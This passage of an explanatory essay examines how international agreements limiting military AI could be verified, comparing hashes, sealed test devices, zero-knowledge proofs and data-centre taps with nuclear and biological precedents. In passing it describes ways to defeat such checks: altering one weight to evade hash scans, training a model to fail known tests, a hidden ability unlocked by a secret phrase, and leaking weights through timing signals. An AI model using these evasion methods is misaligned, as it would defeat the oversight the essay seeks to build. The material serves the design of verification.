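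A much bigger question is whether one copy would matter. An officer with a general-purpose model on one laptop could get help planning an attack, but a general-purpose model on one drone would hardly change a war. A rival that cared only about violations involving at least 100 of 10,000 drones would again need to check only about 295 of them. Choosing d therefore means making the old judgment about military significance. Mayhew and colleagues expect nuclear disarmament to make that judgment harder too. A hidden tenth of 4,000 warheads matters less than a hidden tenth of 100, and once states have given up all their warheads, even one or two might matter.

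A state that wants 100 illegal missiles or warheads has to make and store all 100, but it can keep a single copy of a forbidden model until a crisis and then load it onto 100 drones. The compressed general model described earlier is 3.5 gigabytes, so a network connection of one gigabit per second would carry it to another computer in 28 seconds. If each computer that received the file passed it on, the number of copies would double every 28 seconds, and all 10,000 computers could have one in less than seven minutes. Drones at scattered bases would take longer, but probably hours rather than months. A peacetime inspection would then have to find the one stored copy, so d would be 1 again.

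The exception is a violation that needs a lot of hardware. If the forbidden model ran only on hundreds of specialised chips, d would depend on the number of chips, and chips cannot be copied over a network. This is the main attraction of proposals to register AI chips.

### A hash as a seal

The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's latch. Anyone can cut the wire, but replacing the seal unnoticed is difficult because the agency records the unique marks inside each cap beforehand and compares them when the seal comes back. If the seal is intact, inspectors can assume that the container still holds what they measured and need not measure it again.

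A hash gives similar assurance about a file. SHA-256, a standard procedure, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Inspectors can compare the declared model's code with that of the file on a drone without reading the weights. If the codes match, and the computer that calculated them can be trusted, the files are the same.

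A match does not show that the declared model is narrow. Proposals for tracking nuclear warheads have the same limitation. Mayhew and colleagues describe one called the Warhead Passport, which would track declared warheads between storage, repair and military sites without measuring what is inside. It would rely on a false history being hard to invent, since it would have to fit everything the other side already knows about where the warheads are. A rival knows much less about where an opponent's model files have been.

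A match also does not show that the file is the only copy, or that it is the only model on the drone. Copying a file does not change its hash, so the hash cannot reveal copying the way a broken seal reveals that a container was opened. Inspectors could check for a second model by hashing the drone's whole storage, including the empty space. But flight logs and settings change constantly, so the owner would have to keep them in a separate area too small to hold another model.

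Inspectors might also use hashes to search for forbidden files. Anyone can calculate the hash of a published general-purpose model, so a program could scan a base's computers for a list of known hashes without showing inspectors any other files. The scan would catch an operator who had downloaded a model and left it unchanged, but anyone who knew about the scan could defeat it by altering one weight, which would make no noticeable difference to the model's answers.

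The seal's greatest practical weakness is that permitted updates break it too. If the owner retrains the recognition model on pictures of a new enemy vehicle, the hash changes as completely as it would if the update added a new general ability.

### New types and reversible conversions

Missile treaties also had to distinguish routine updates from new weapons. START classed a missile as a new type if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant, if its length or launch weight differed from the old missile's by at least 10 per cent, or if the diameter of its first stage differed by at least 5 per cent. A 5 per cent change in the first stage's length also counted if the missile could throw at least 21 per cent more weight. Smaller changes did not count. A new type had to go through another data exchange and exhibition.

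These thresholds worked fairly well because a missile's size limits what it can do, but they did not prevent arguments. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile and set most of its thresholds at 5 per cent. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new type, then tested the SS-25 and called it an update of the old SS-13. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a second new type, largely because it believed the SS-25 could throw much more weight than the SS-13.

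No comparable threshold exists for the weights of a model. Engineers can change a model's behaviour considerably by fine-tuning it with an added set of adjustments less than 1 per cent of its size. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change nearly every weight but leave its abilities much the same. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor measure of an update's importance.

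The parties could instead base the threshold on the program's structure, which can limit a recognition model's output to positions and labels. The owner would give inspectors one hash for the code that sets this limit and another for the weights. An update that changed only the weights would keep the same "type", and inspectors would re-examine the code only when its hash changed. This would not guarantee good behaviour, since new weights could make the model label ambulances as tanks. It also would not work for a model allowed to write text, because text can express a plan as easily as a maintenance note.

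Conversions caused a different problem. START and New START let a country remove a weapon from the count by converting it so that it could no longer be used for the forbidden purpose, and the other side could then inspect the result. In 2018 Russia refused to accept some American conversions under New START, arguing that it could not confirm they were irreversible. The United States had disabled four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Reversing this work would at least have meant opening up submarines or refitting aircraft, which takes time and may attract attention.

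Developers can train a general model to lose a skill, but further fine-tuning often restores it, and the owner can keep a copy of the original. An inspector could confirm that the retrained model performs badly on certain tests, but not that every copy of the original has been deleted.

### The cost of checking every update

Suppose a state has 40 declared AI systems in service and updates each one every two weeks, or 1,040 updates a year. Notifying other parties of each update would be manageable, since the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in New START's first 11 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. But they carried out only 33 inspections between them in that time, and re-inspecting a system after every update would require more than 1,000 inspections a year in one country alone.

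If five inspectors needed a week to test each new file, the tests would take 26,000 working days a year, or about 118 full-time inspectors. They would then have to confirm that the tested file was the one installed. If 50 drones with the wrong file would matter in a fleet of 500, inspectors would need to check 30 drones, according to the sampling formula. At half an hour a drone, doing this after every update would occupy about nine more people. Most of the inspectors' time would therefore go to judging the new file, which cannot be done with a hash.

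Employing 127 people would cost around $13 million a year at the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors, and more than $60 million at the lowest salary the Uppsala study gives for senior AI engineers. The higher figure is not far below the OPCW's whole budget. Rich states could afford either, but they have rejected smaller burdens. According to Mayhew and colleagues, cost was the main reason the United States and Russia replaced START instead of extending it.

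Delay may be a more serious objection than money. A week of testing would take up half of the two weeks each update is in use, and no army at war would fly drones that miss a newly camouflaged vehicle while foreign inspectors finish their tests. The agreement could let the owner install updates immediately and have inspectors test them later, but until then no outsider would have checked the model in use. Or inspectors could test a random 5 per cent of updates, 52 a year. A state that needed one forbidden update would then have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a test, and it could replace the file two weeks later.

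### Germs and the failed protocol

Arms control has some experience with dual-use items that multiply. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for weapons, but not their use in medicine or research. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have about a million descendants after ten hours. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and IAEA-style accounting would be pointless, because a laboratory could remove an invisible amount of anthrax from a flask and grow as much as it wanted elsewhere.

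The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned of its true size mainly from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added verification. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations. The drafters wanted familiarity with the declared sites, not a count of germs, to make a weapons programme harder to hide among them.

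The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve confidence that states were complying and would do little to deter those that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiations needed consensus, so they stopped. Several other governments disliked parts of the draft, especially those on export controls, and it might have failed even with American support.

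Mahley complained that the visits were both too weak and too intrusive. Visits can be both when the activity they check is small, easy to hide and common in civil industry, because inspectors would see many legitimate secrets at declared laboratories while a cheat could work in an undeclared one. Supporters replied that the visits did not have to catch every cheat to be useful, because they would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The same argument would probably arise over AI. The American objection would be stronger there, because a biological weapons programme at least needs equipment to grow germs in quantity and spread them, whereas a copied model is ready to use.

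Governments did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among its seven subjects. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), the group ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report and scheduled an extra session for February.

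CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, records that by the end of the group's August 2026 session delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, including almost all the sub-paragraphs on verification. Those sub-paragraphs list what a further working group would discuss, so the group is further from a verification system than the figure suggests. In a United Nations transcript, the delegate introducing three of them explains that they cover prohibited activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery, while leaving experts free to decide the details. The United States had raised questions about whether any future arrangement should be legally binding, and India wanted it to apply equally to all members. Russia and Iran had objected to other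 parts of the report at recent sessions, and any member can block the whole text, including the parts already agreed.

The group's last scheduled session began on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned delegates that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, had told them that the process could implode if they failed to agree.

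Guthrie points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit even though it lacks verification. This offers some hope for an AI agreement that inspectors could not fully check. But germs are slow, hard to control and dangerous to the side that uses them, so many armies may not have wanted them much anyway. A general-purpose model that helps to plan attacks has none of these drawbacks, so a ban on it would have to overcome a much stronger temptation.

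## Trusting the inspector's computer without exposing secrets

The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol partly because inspectors' visits might have exposed secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind.

### Why access is dangerous

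Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to stop. When they fail to agree, the usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why it often refuses. In their mathematical model, one state may arm while another monitors it.

An agreement in this model has to meet two requirements. The risk of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. Inspectors must also not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If τ is the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, an agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access gives

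τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Here τ_min is the lowest probability that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. τ_min is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power. Other secrets at the same site lower τ_max. If satellites and spies already provide τ_min, inspections are unnecessary.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because states could give inspectors enough access to detect any violation at once.

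In Iraq, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Most of Iraq's obstruction involved such sites, and American officials took it as a sign of hidden weapons.

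Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built. They did not limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how much some of Britain's stocks of war material had shrunk. In the INF talks of the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty had narrower inspections, such as the partial X-rays at Votkinsk, which protected the design of permitted missiles.

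These cases show that officials worried about exposing secrets, but not how many agreements the worry prevented. Coe and Vaynman point out that the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Other causes also mattered, such as German and Japanese ambitions in the 1930s and the change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev.

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the conflict, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. Researchers have spent decades trying to build a machine that can do this job.

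### Two kinds of trust in one device

Most of this work concerns nuclear warheads. A future treaty might require states to dismantle them, and inspectors would need to confirm that a closed container held one. A warhead's radiation can identify it but also reveals secrets of its design. Managed access would not help, because the host cannot cover the object that inspectors need to measure.

An information barrier is a device that measures radiation but shows only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Most contain a computer, so arms control specialists have already had to work out how to verify software in their own instruments.

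The host must be sure that the device will not leak secrets, even if it breaks down. Establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has not added a hidden switch to turn it green. Establishing that is called authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that either is fairly easy alone, but that both parties want to be the last to handle the device. The inspector worries about a hidden switch if the host has it last, and the host worries about a hidden transmitter if the inspector does.

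Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes what it measures. In outline, it works like this:

1. A detector outside the closed container registers gamma rays and their energies.
2. A small computer counts the rays at each energy. The resulting spectrum may be secret.
3. The software uses the spectrum to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in weapons plutonium.
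4. It compares the ratio with an agreed threshold.
5. The device displays "pass" or "fail" and keeps the measurements inside.

The team tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in 2012, and tested an improved version in 2014. They wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and assembly code, which is much closer to the chip's own instructions, to see which version was easier to authenticate. They still described the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the hosts would not explain how their containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether someone might fool the detector.

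A pass also proves only that the container holds plutonium of the right kind, which need not be in a warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* notes that a host who knows the thresholds in such a test also knows which deceptions will pass. The alternative is to compare an object's whole radiation pattern with a template, the pattern of a warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. Cheating is harder with a template, but the template is secret, so the parties have to store it safely.

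### Old processors and random choices

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a template device built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. The chip is too limited to hide much in, and its designers in the 1970s had no reason to rig it for a warhead inspection.

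The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands and calculates how far the result differs from the template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the number of rays from the inspected object in band i, and Tᵢ is the number in the template. Similar objects give a low total. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, across 150 measurements of each. At the radiation levels expected in a real inspection, one measurement would take two or three minutes.

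Kütt and Glaser used laboratory sources rather than warheads. Both sides would still have to check the newer parts that connect the computer to the detector. Earlier devices were much more complicated, and one used a Windows XP computer. By 2019, after almost thirty years of research, no device had won wide acceptance.

Another approach lets the inspector choose among identical devices. The two sides design the device together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspector then picks one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host never has to release a device that has measured a warhead, but cannot know in advance which copy the inspector will examine.

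If the host tampers with one of ten copies, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use that copy, and the same chance that the inspector will take it home and find the change. Tampering with five raises the host's chance of cheating undetected to about 28 per cent, but gives the inspector a 50 per cent chance of taking home an altered copy.

These figures assume that the examination would reveal any tampering and that nobody alters the chosen device afterwards. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warn that a large device in the host's building can be particularly hard to guard. They conclude that random selection changes the authentication problem but does not solve it. Inspectors can also test the device in place. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes experiments that exposed two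 types of tampering by feeding test inputs to a radiation detector and comparing its responses.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed avoiding the secret measurement. It borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

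Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

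To check a warhead, the host sends neutrons through the object towards a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern would normally form a secret image. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. If a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets through 400, the host preloads that detector with 800. A genuine warhead then brings the total to about 1,200 at every detector, and the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that let through 500 would produce 1,300, well outside the usual random variation of about 35.

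The host could prepare a negative that matches a fake warhead, so the inspector waits until the last moment to decide which detectors to use with the suspect object and which to use with a reference warhead. With one suspect object and one reference warhead, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the pairing it needs, and a 1 in 32 chance of getting it five times in a row.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the method with aluminium and steel blocks in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. The system confirmed matching arrangements and could detect significant differences. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*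 reports a later experiment that used a secret filter to hide an object's properties. Inspectors could learn the combined mass of the object and filter, but not the mass of the object alone.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praise the inspector's late choice but identify serious difficulties. The method shows only that objects match, so without a genuine reference warhead, all of the objects could be empty containers. Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the host places a warhead slightly out of line, its edges appear in the picture. Even tiny errors could add up over many inspections.

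### Instruments that rivals accepted

States have accepted each other's instruments when the measurements revealed less. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how accurately distant seismographs could measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site.

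The American method used a cable in a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Equipment so close to the device might also pick up design secrets, so the two sides had to agree beforehand on what each could bring. They included this method in a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

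The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its rules bar ordinary cameras from showing details finer than 30 centimetres. When members replaced film with digital cameras, the detail in a picture also depended on software, so foreign experts had to examine how the cameras processed their data. They also compared pictures of targets on the ground to find how low an aircraft could fly without breaking the limit.

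That test might have missed a hidden high-resolution setting, so the treaty also let the host inspect the aircraft before a flight, put its own people on board and receive copies of the pictures. Certification could still become a political dispute. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then approved it days later. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

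### A sealed test for a secret model

An agreed device could test the drone's model in a similar way. The owner would load the declared file onto the device in a shielded room. The device would calculate the file's hash, give the model some tasks and score its answers. Inspectors would see the hash, and a green light if the model recognised vehicles but failed to plan attacks.

Inspectors would first have to trust the file's identity. This is much easier than comparing warheads, because matching hashes show that two files are identical. The UK-Norway device used an 8-bit chip running at 16 megahertz, which could calculate the hash of a 100-megabyte recognition model in about an hour. Inspectors could therefore remove a drone's storage and check it with a very simple device. But the Sandia objection still applies, because the matching files could all be general models.

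Choosing the tasks creates another conflict. The owner can train the model to fail any tasks it sees beforehand, but if it can't see them, it may fear, as in a joint test, that the rival will use them to find the model's weaknesses. Inspectors could draw tasks at random from an approved collection, though this would still miss an ability that the model shows only when given a secret phrase.

The chip is the hardest part to trust. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. A 6502 would be too slow to replace it. A language model with seven billion weights needs about seven billion multiplications to produce each fragment of a word. At 100 clock cycles per multiplication, a 6502 running at one megahertz would take about eight days per fragment, even if it had enough memory. Image-recognition models usually have fewer weights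 but use many of them repeatedly for each picture, so they would also be too slow to be practical.

Random selection would help less with computers than with simple devices, because inspectors could not check every transistor in the copy they took home. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that someone can tamper with hardware below the level of individual transistors. Random selection also could not avoid a fault that the manufacturer built into every copy.

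Old hardware would keep some of its advantage in AI inspections. A graphics card from 2016 with eight gigabytes of memory could run the compressed seven-billion-weight model described earlier. The card would still have billions of transistors, but its designers would have had little reason to rig it to cheat in an AI inspection. Inspectors would also have to trust its software.

Another option is to use a complex computer for the calculation and a simple chip to control the output. One American warhead device took measurements with a Windows computer but used a simple 8-bit chip for the barrier. For an AI test, the rival could bring two identical computers and let the owner choose one to dismantle and one to use. The computer chosen for use would run the model in the shielded room and send its score through a simple chip that controlled the light. The owner would then destroy that computer.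 The rival could trust the calculation because it had supplied the machine, as long as both sides guarded it until the test ended. The owner would have to trust the room and the simple chip to keep the weights from escaping.

### What cryptography can add

Some modern processors have protected areas that run a program and sign a statement of what they ran. In 2025 a University of Cambridge team built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which used such an area to test a published language model. The design can keep the model secret from the tester and the test data secret from the model's owner.

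That October, however, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how to extract the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors by tapping a server's memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A cloud company can reduce this risk by locking its server room, but an arms inspector has less protection because the suspected party may own the room.

A digital zero-knowledge proof lets the rival check a test result without trusting the owner's chip or seeing the weights. The owner publishes a code that commits it to one model file, runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that this file earned the stated score. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo produced a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 300 tasks with one run each would take about three days, which is acceptable for an occasional inspection.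 The proof would not show that the drone used the same file, or that the tasks were good enough to reveal a general model.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check records of warheads without disclosing sensitive details. It combines hash functions, including one from a Russian standard, so that neither country has to rely only on the other's cryptography. An AI agreement could combine hash functions in the same way for model files. The prototype checks records rather than warheads, so it cannot detect a false record that is consistent with all the others.

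### When better analysis exposes more

Daley warns that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also infer more secrets from the same access. The main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, with records of chip use as evidence. The host could respond by giving inspectors less data, since they would need less to detect a violation. This would make its secrets safer only if AI analysis improved more at detecting violations than at inferring secrets.

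Open Skies raised a similar concern. In 2016 Vincent Stewart, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress he worried about what Russia could learn by processing digital pictures from its flights. A government can also keep such pictures and analyse them again years later with better software.

One way to protect secrets is to limit the computer's output. Even with better analysis, a rival could not extract the model's weights from a single pass-or-fail result, but it would learn much more from separate scores for 300 tasks. Even one result can be valuable if it shows whether the model recognises a tank under a particular camouflage net, so the parties would have to restrict the questions too. They would also have to hide how long the computer took and how much power it used, and limit repeat tests, since small leaks can accumulate.

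Narrow outputs are also hard for the inspector to interpret. A red light might mean a forbidden model, a faulty computer or a badly chosen task, and finding out which could require the access that the device was meant to avoid. The inspector would still have doubts after a green light, because the test might have missed some of the model's abilities. Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use such doubts to demand more assurance, which would put pressure on negotiators to allow more detailed outputs again.

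## Inspecting the computing hardware instead of the model

A sealed test can evaluate only the model that its owner submits. To find undeclared models, researchers have proposed inspecting the computers that produce them, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Inspectors track these materials rather than every copy of a bomb design because a design is useless without the material. A state that wanted a powerful AI model would likewise need advanced chips, which cannot be copied like files.

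### The chips-as-uranium argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerously capable model takes an enormous amount of computing to train.
2. Computing on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and fill buildings that outsiders can see.
3. Inspectors can count the chips and keep track of them.
4. Inspectors can check what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets.

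If all four are true, a state could not make such a model in secret, and it would matter less that a finished model is easy to copy.

Baker's 2023 study provided the historical support for this idea. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and the material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for civil nuclear programmes, US-Soviet missiles and nuclear tests. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably safeguards that concentrated on declared sites. The record is encouraging but limited, because it includes only a few known attempts at serious violations and would omit any that went undetected.

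Baker concluded that verifying AI rules could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to start with a limited system that they could extend quickly, as Washington and Moscow did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

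The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argued that nuclear weapons and large AI models differ in most ways but both depend on finite physical inputs. Chips may even be easier to control, judging by the number of manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield adds that the argument would be weaker if more computing stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods or ways to spread training over many sites.

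*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could put this argument into practice. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several modest sites can work together as one large one. At each known site, they would compare the chip-hours available with those used by verified jobs, to check that too few were left for a forbidden training run.

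Scher and Thiergart also suggested limiting the cables so that a group of 128 chips would have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the far larger streams of numbers that chips exchange when they train a model together. They judged that most of their methods needed years of development, although inspectors with physical access could often work without these methods.

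### What a satellite can measure

Outsiders can estimate how much power a data center's computers could use, even without access to the site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied commercial satellite pictures of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers inside could use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably contains no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four finished buildings could supply an estimated 286 megawatts to their computers.

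The pictures also showed which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the signs by date, including water vapour above the towers, parked cars, and coloured smears on the cooling fans that indicate the blades were turning. By August, three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Epoch AI needed other information, such as Huawei's chip sales and a reported figure for how full the racks were. It estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 36,000 to 141,000.

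The estimate is strong evidence that large computing sites are visible, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can count chips, because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. Huawei could also widen the range by publishing less. A turning fan shows that computers are producing heat, but not what they are calculating.

### Six ways to check a data centre

Inspectors would therefore need evidence from inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For declared work, the layers have to show that the owner trained and used its models as claimed, and that the models have the properties the rules require. They also have to show that known data centres account for all their computing and that there are no hidden ones.

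| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip's own log of what it runs | Some versions are common, but chipmakers would need to adopt designs that rival states had vetted |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Needs suitable taps and a way to prove that the traffic came only from the declared job |
| **Analogue sensors** | Power use and other physical signs | Needs sensors, tamper-proof cases and good predictions of the power each job should use |
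| **Whistleblower programmes** | What staff choose to report | Ready to set up, but of unknown effectiveness |
| **Staff interviews** | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and has precedents, but staff may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepts reveal | In use already, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect states to be able to evade the three hardware layers until there is substantial progress on those problems, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

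The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but their record is mixed. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its true size stayed hidden until a defector revealed it. These layers may also be less independent of each other than they look, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

A report from Oxford, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more optimistic. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verifying some of them would need only existing hardware, while others would need major investment in monitoring equipment.

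Researchers have begun testing parts of the hardware layers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Measuring one chip is much easier than monitoring a hall of thousands whose owner is trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expected telling jobs apart by power use to be difficult against a well-resourced state.

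### Checking one job

The most detailed plan for existing data centres comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that also employed Scher and Thiergart and that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A check would work like this:

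1. **Record.** Optical splitters on the data centre's cables send a copy of the traffic to a simple device, the network tap. The owner stores the full record.
2. **Commit.** The tap calculates a hash of each stretch of traffic, signs it and sends it to the inspectors, who do not receive the traffic itself. This seals the owner's record.
3. **Sample.** Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
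4. **Recompute.** The owner brings the matching records and the model file into a sealed room with no outside connection. Computers there confirm that the records fit the hashes, then run the job again.
5. **Compare.** If the new output matches the recorded one, the declared model did the declared work. Only an agreed verdict leaves the room.

The design is meant to avoid the trust problem that has troubled warhead inspectors for decades. A passive splitter has no electronics in which to hide a switch, so each side can process its copy of the light on chips it trusts. In the sealed room, several different computers would repeat the calculation and check each other's results. Guards and cameras would still have to ensure that nobody rewired the taps.

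Random sampling keeps the work manageable. As in the joint tests of a model, 300 random checks would very probably catch a violation that affects 1 per cent of the jobs. Cankaya argues that this is enough because being caught even once would defeat a state's attempt to cheat secretly.

But a secret training run might send nothing through the outside cables until it finished. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on stopping the trained weights from getting out unnoticed. They would tap every cable and add a gateway that removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the site would also need searches at the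 door, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow in its inspections.

False alarms may be a harder problem. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If one legitimate job in a million failed to match because of a random memory error, inspectors would have several unexplained mismatches every day. A party caught cheating could blame a memory error, and a suspicious rival could treat every mismatch as proof of cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation that always attributes a mismatch to either a fault or cheating, but leaves its design open. Parties to past treaties never resolved ambiguous evidence so reliably.

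Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. Producing them still takes a lot of computation, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) examines how better hardware could make this more efficient.

Nobody has yet tested the whole system against a hostile owner. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and underfunded, and reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. This gap is serious because Chinese engineers would have to check for themselves that the taps were safe.

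### A treaty that gathers the chips

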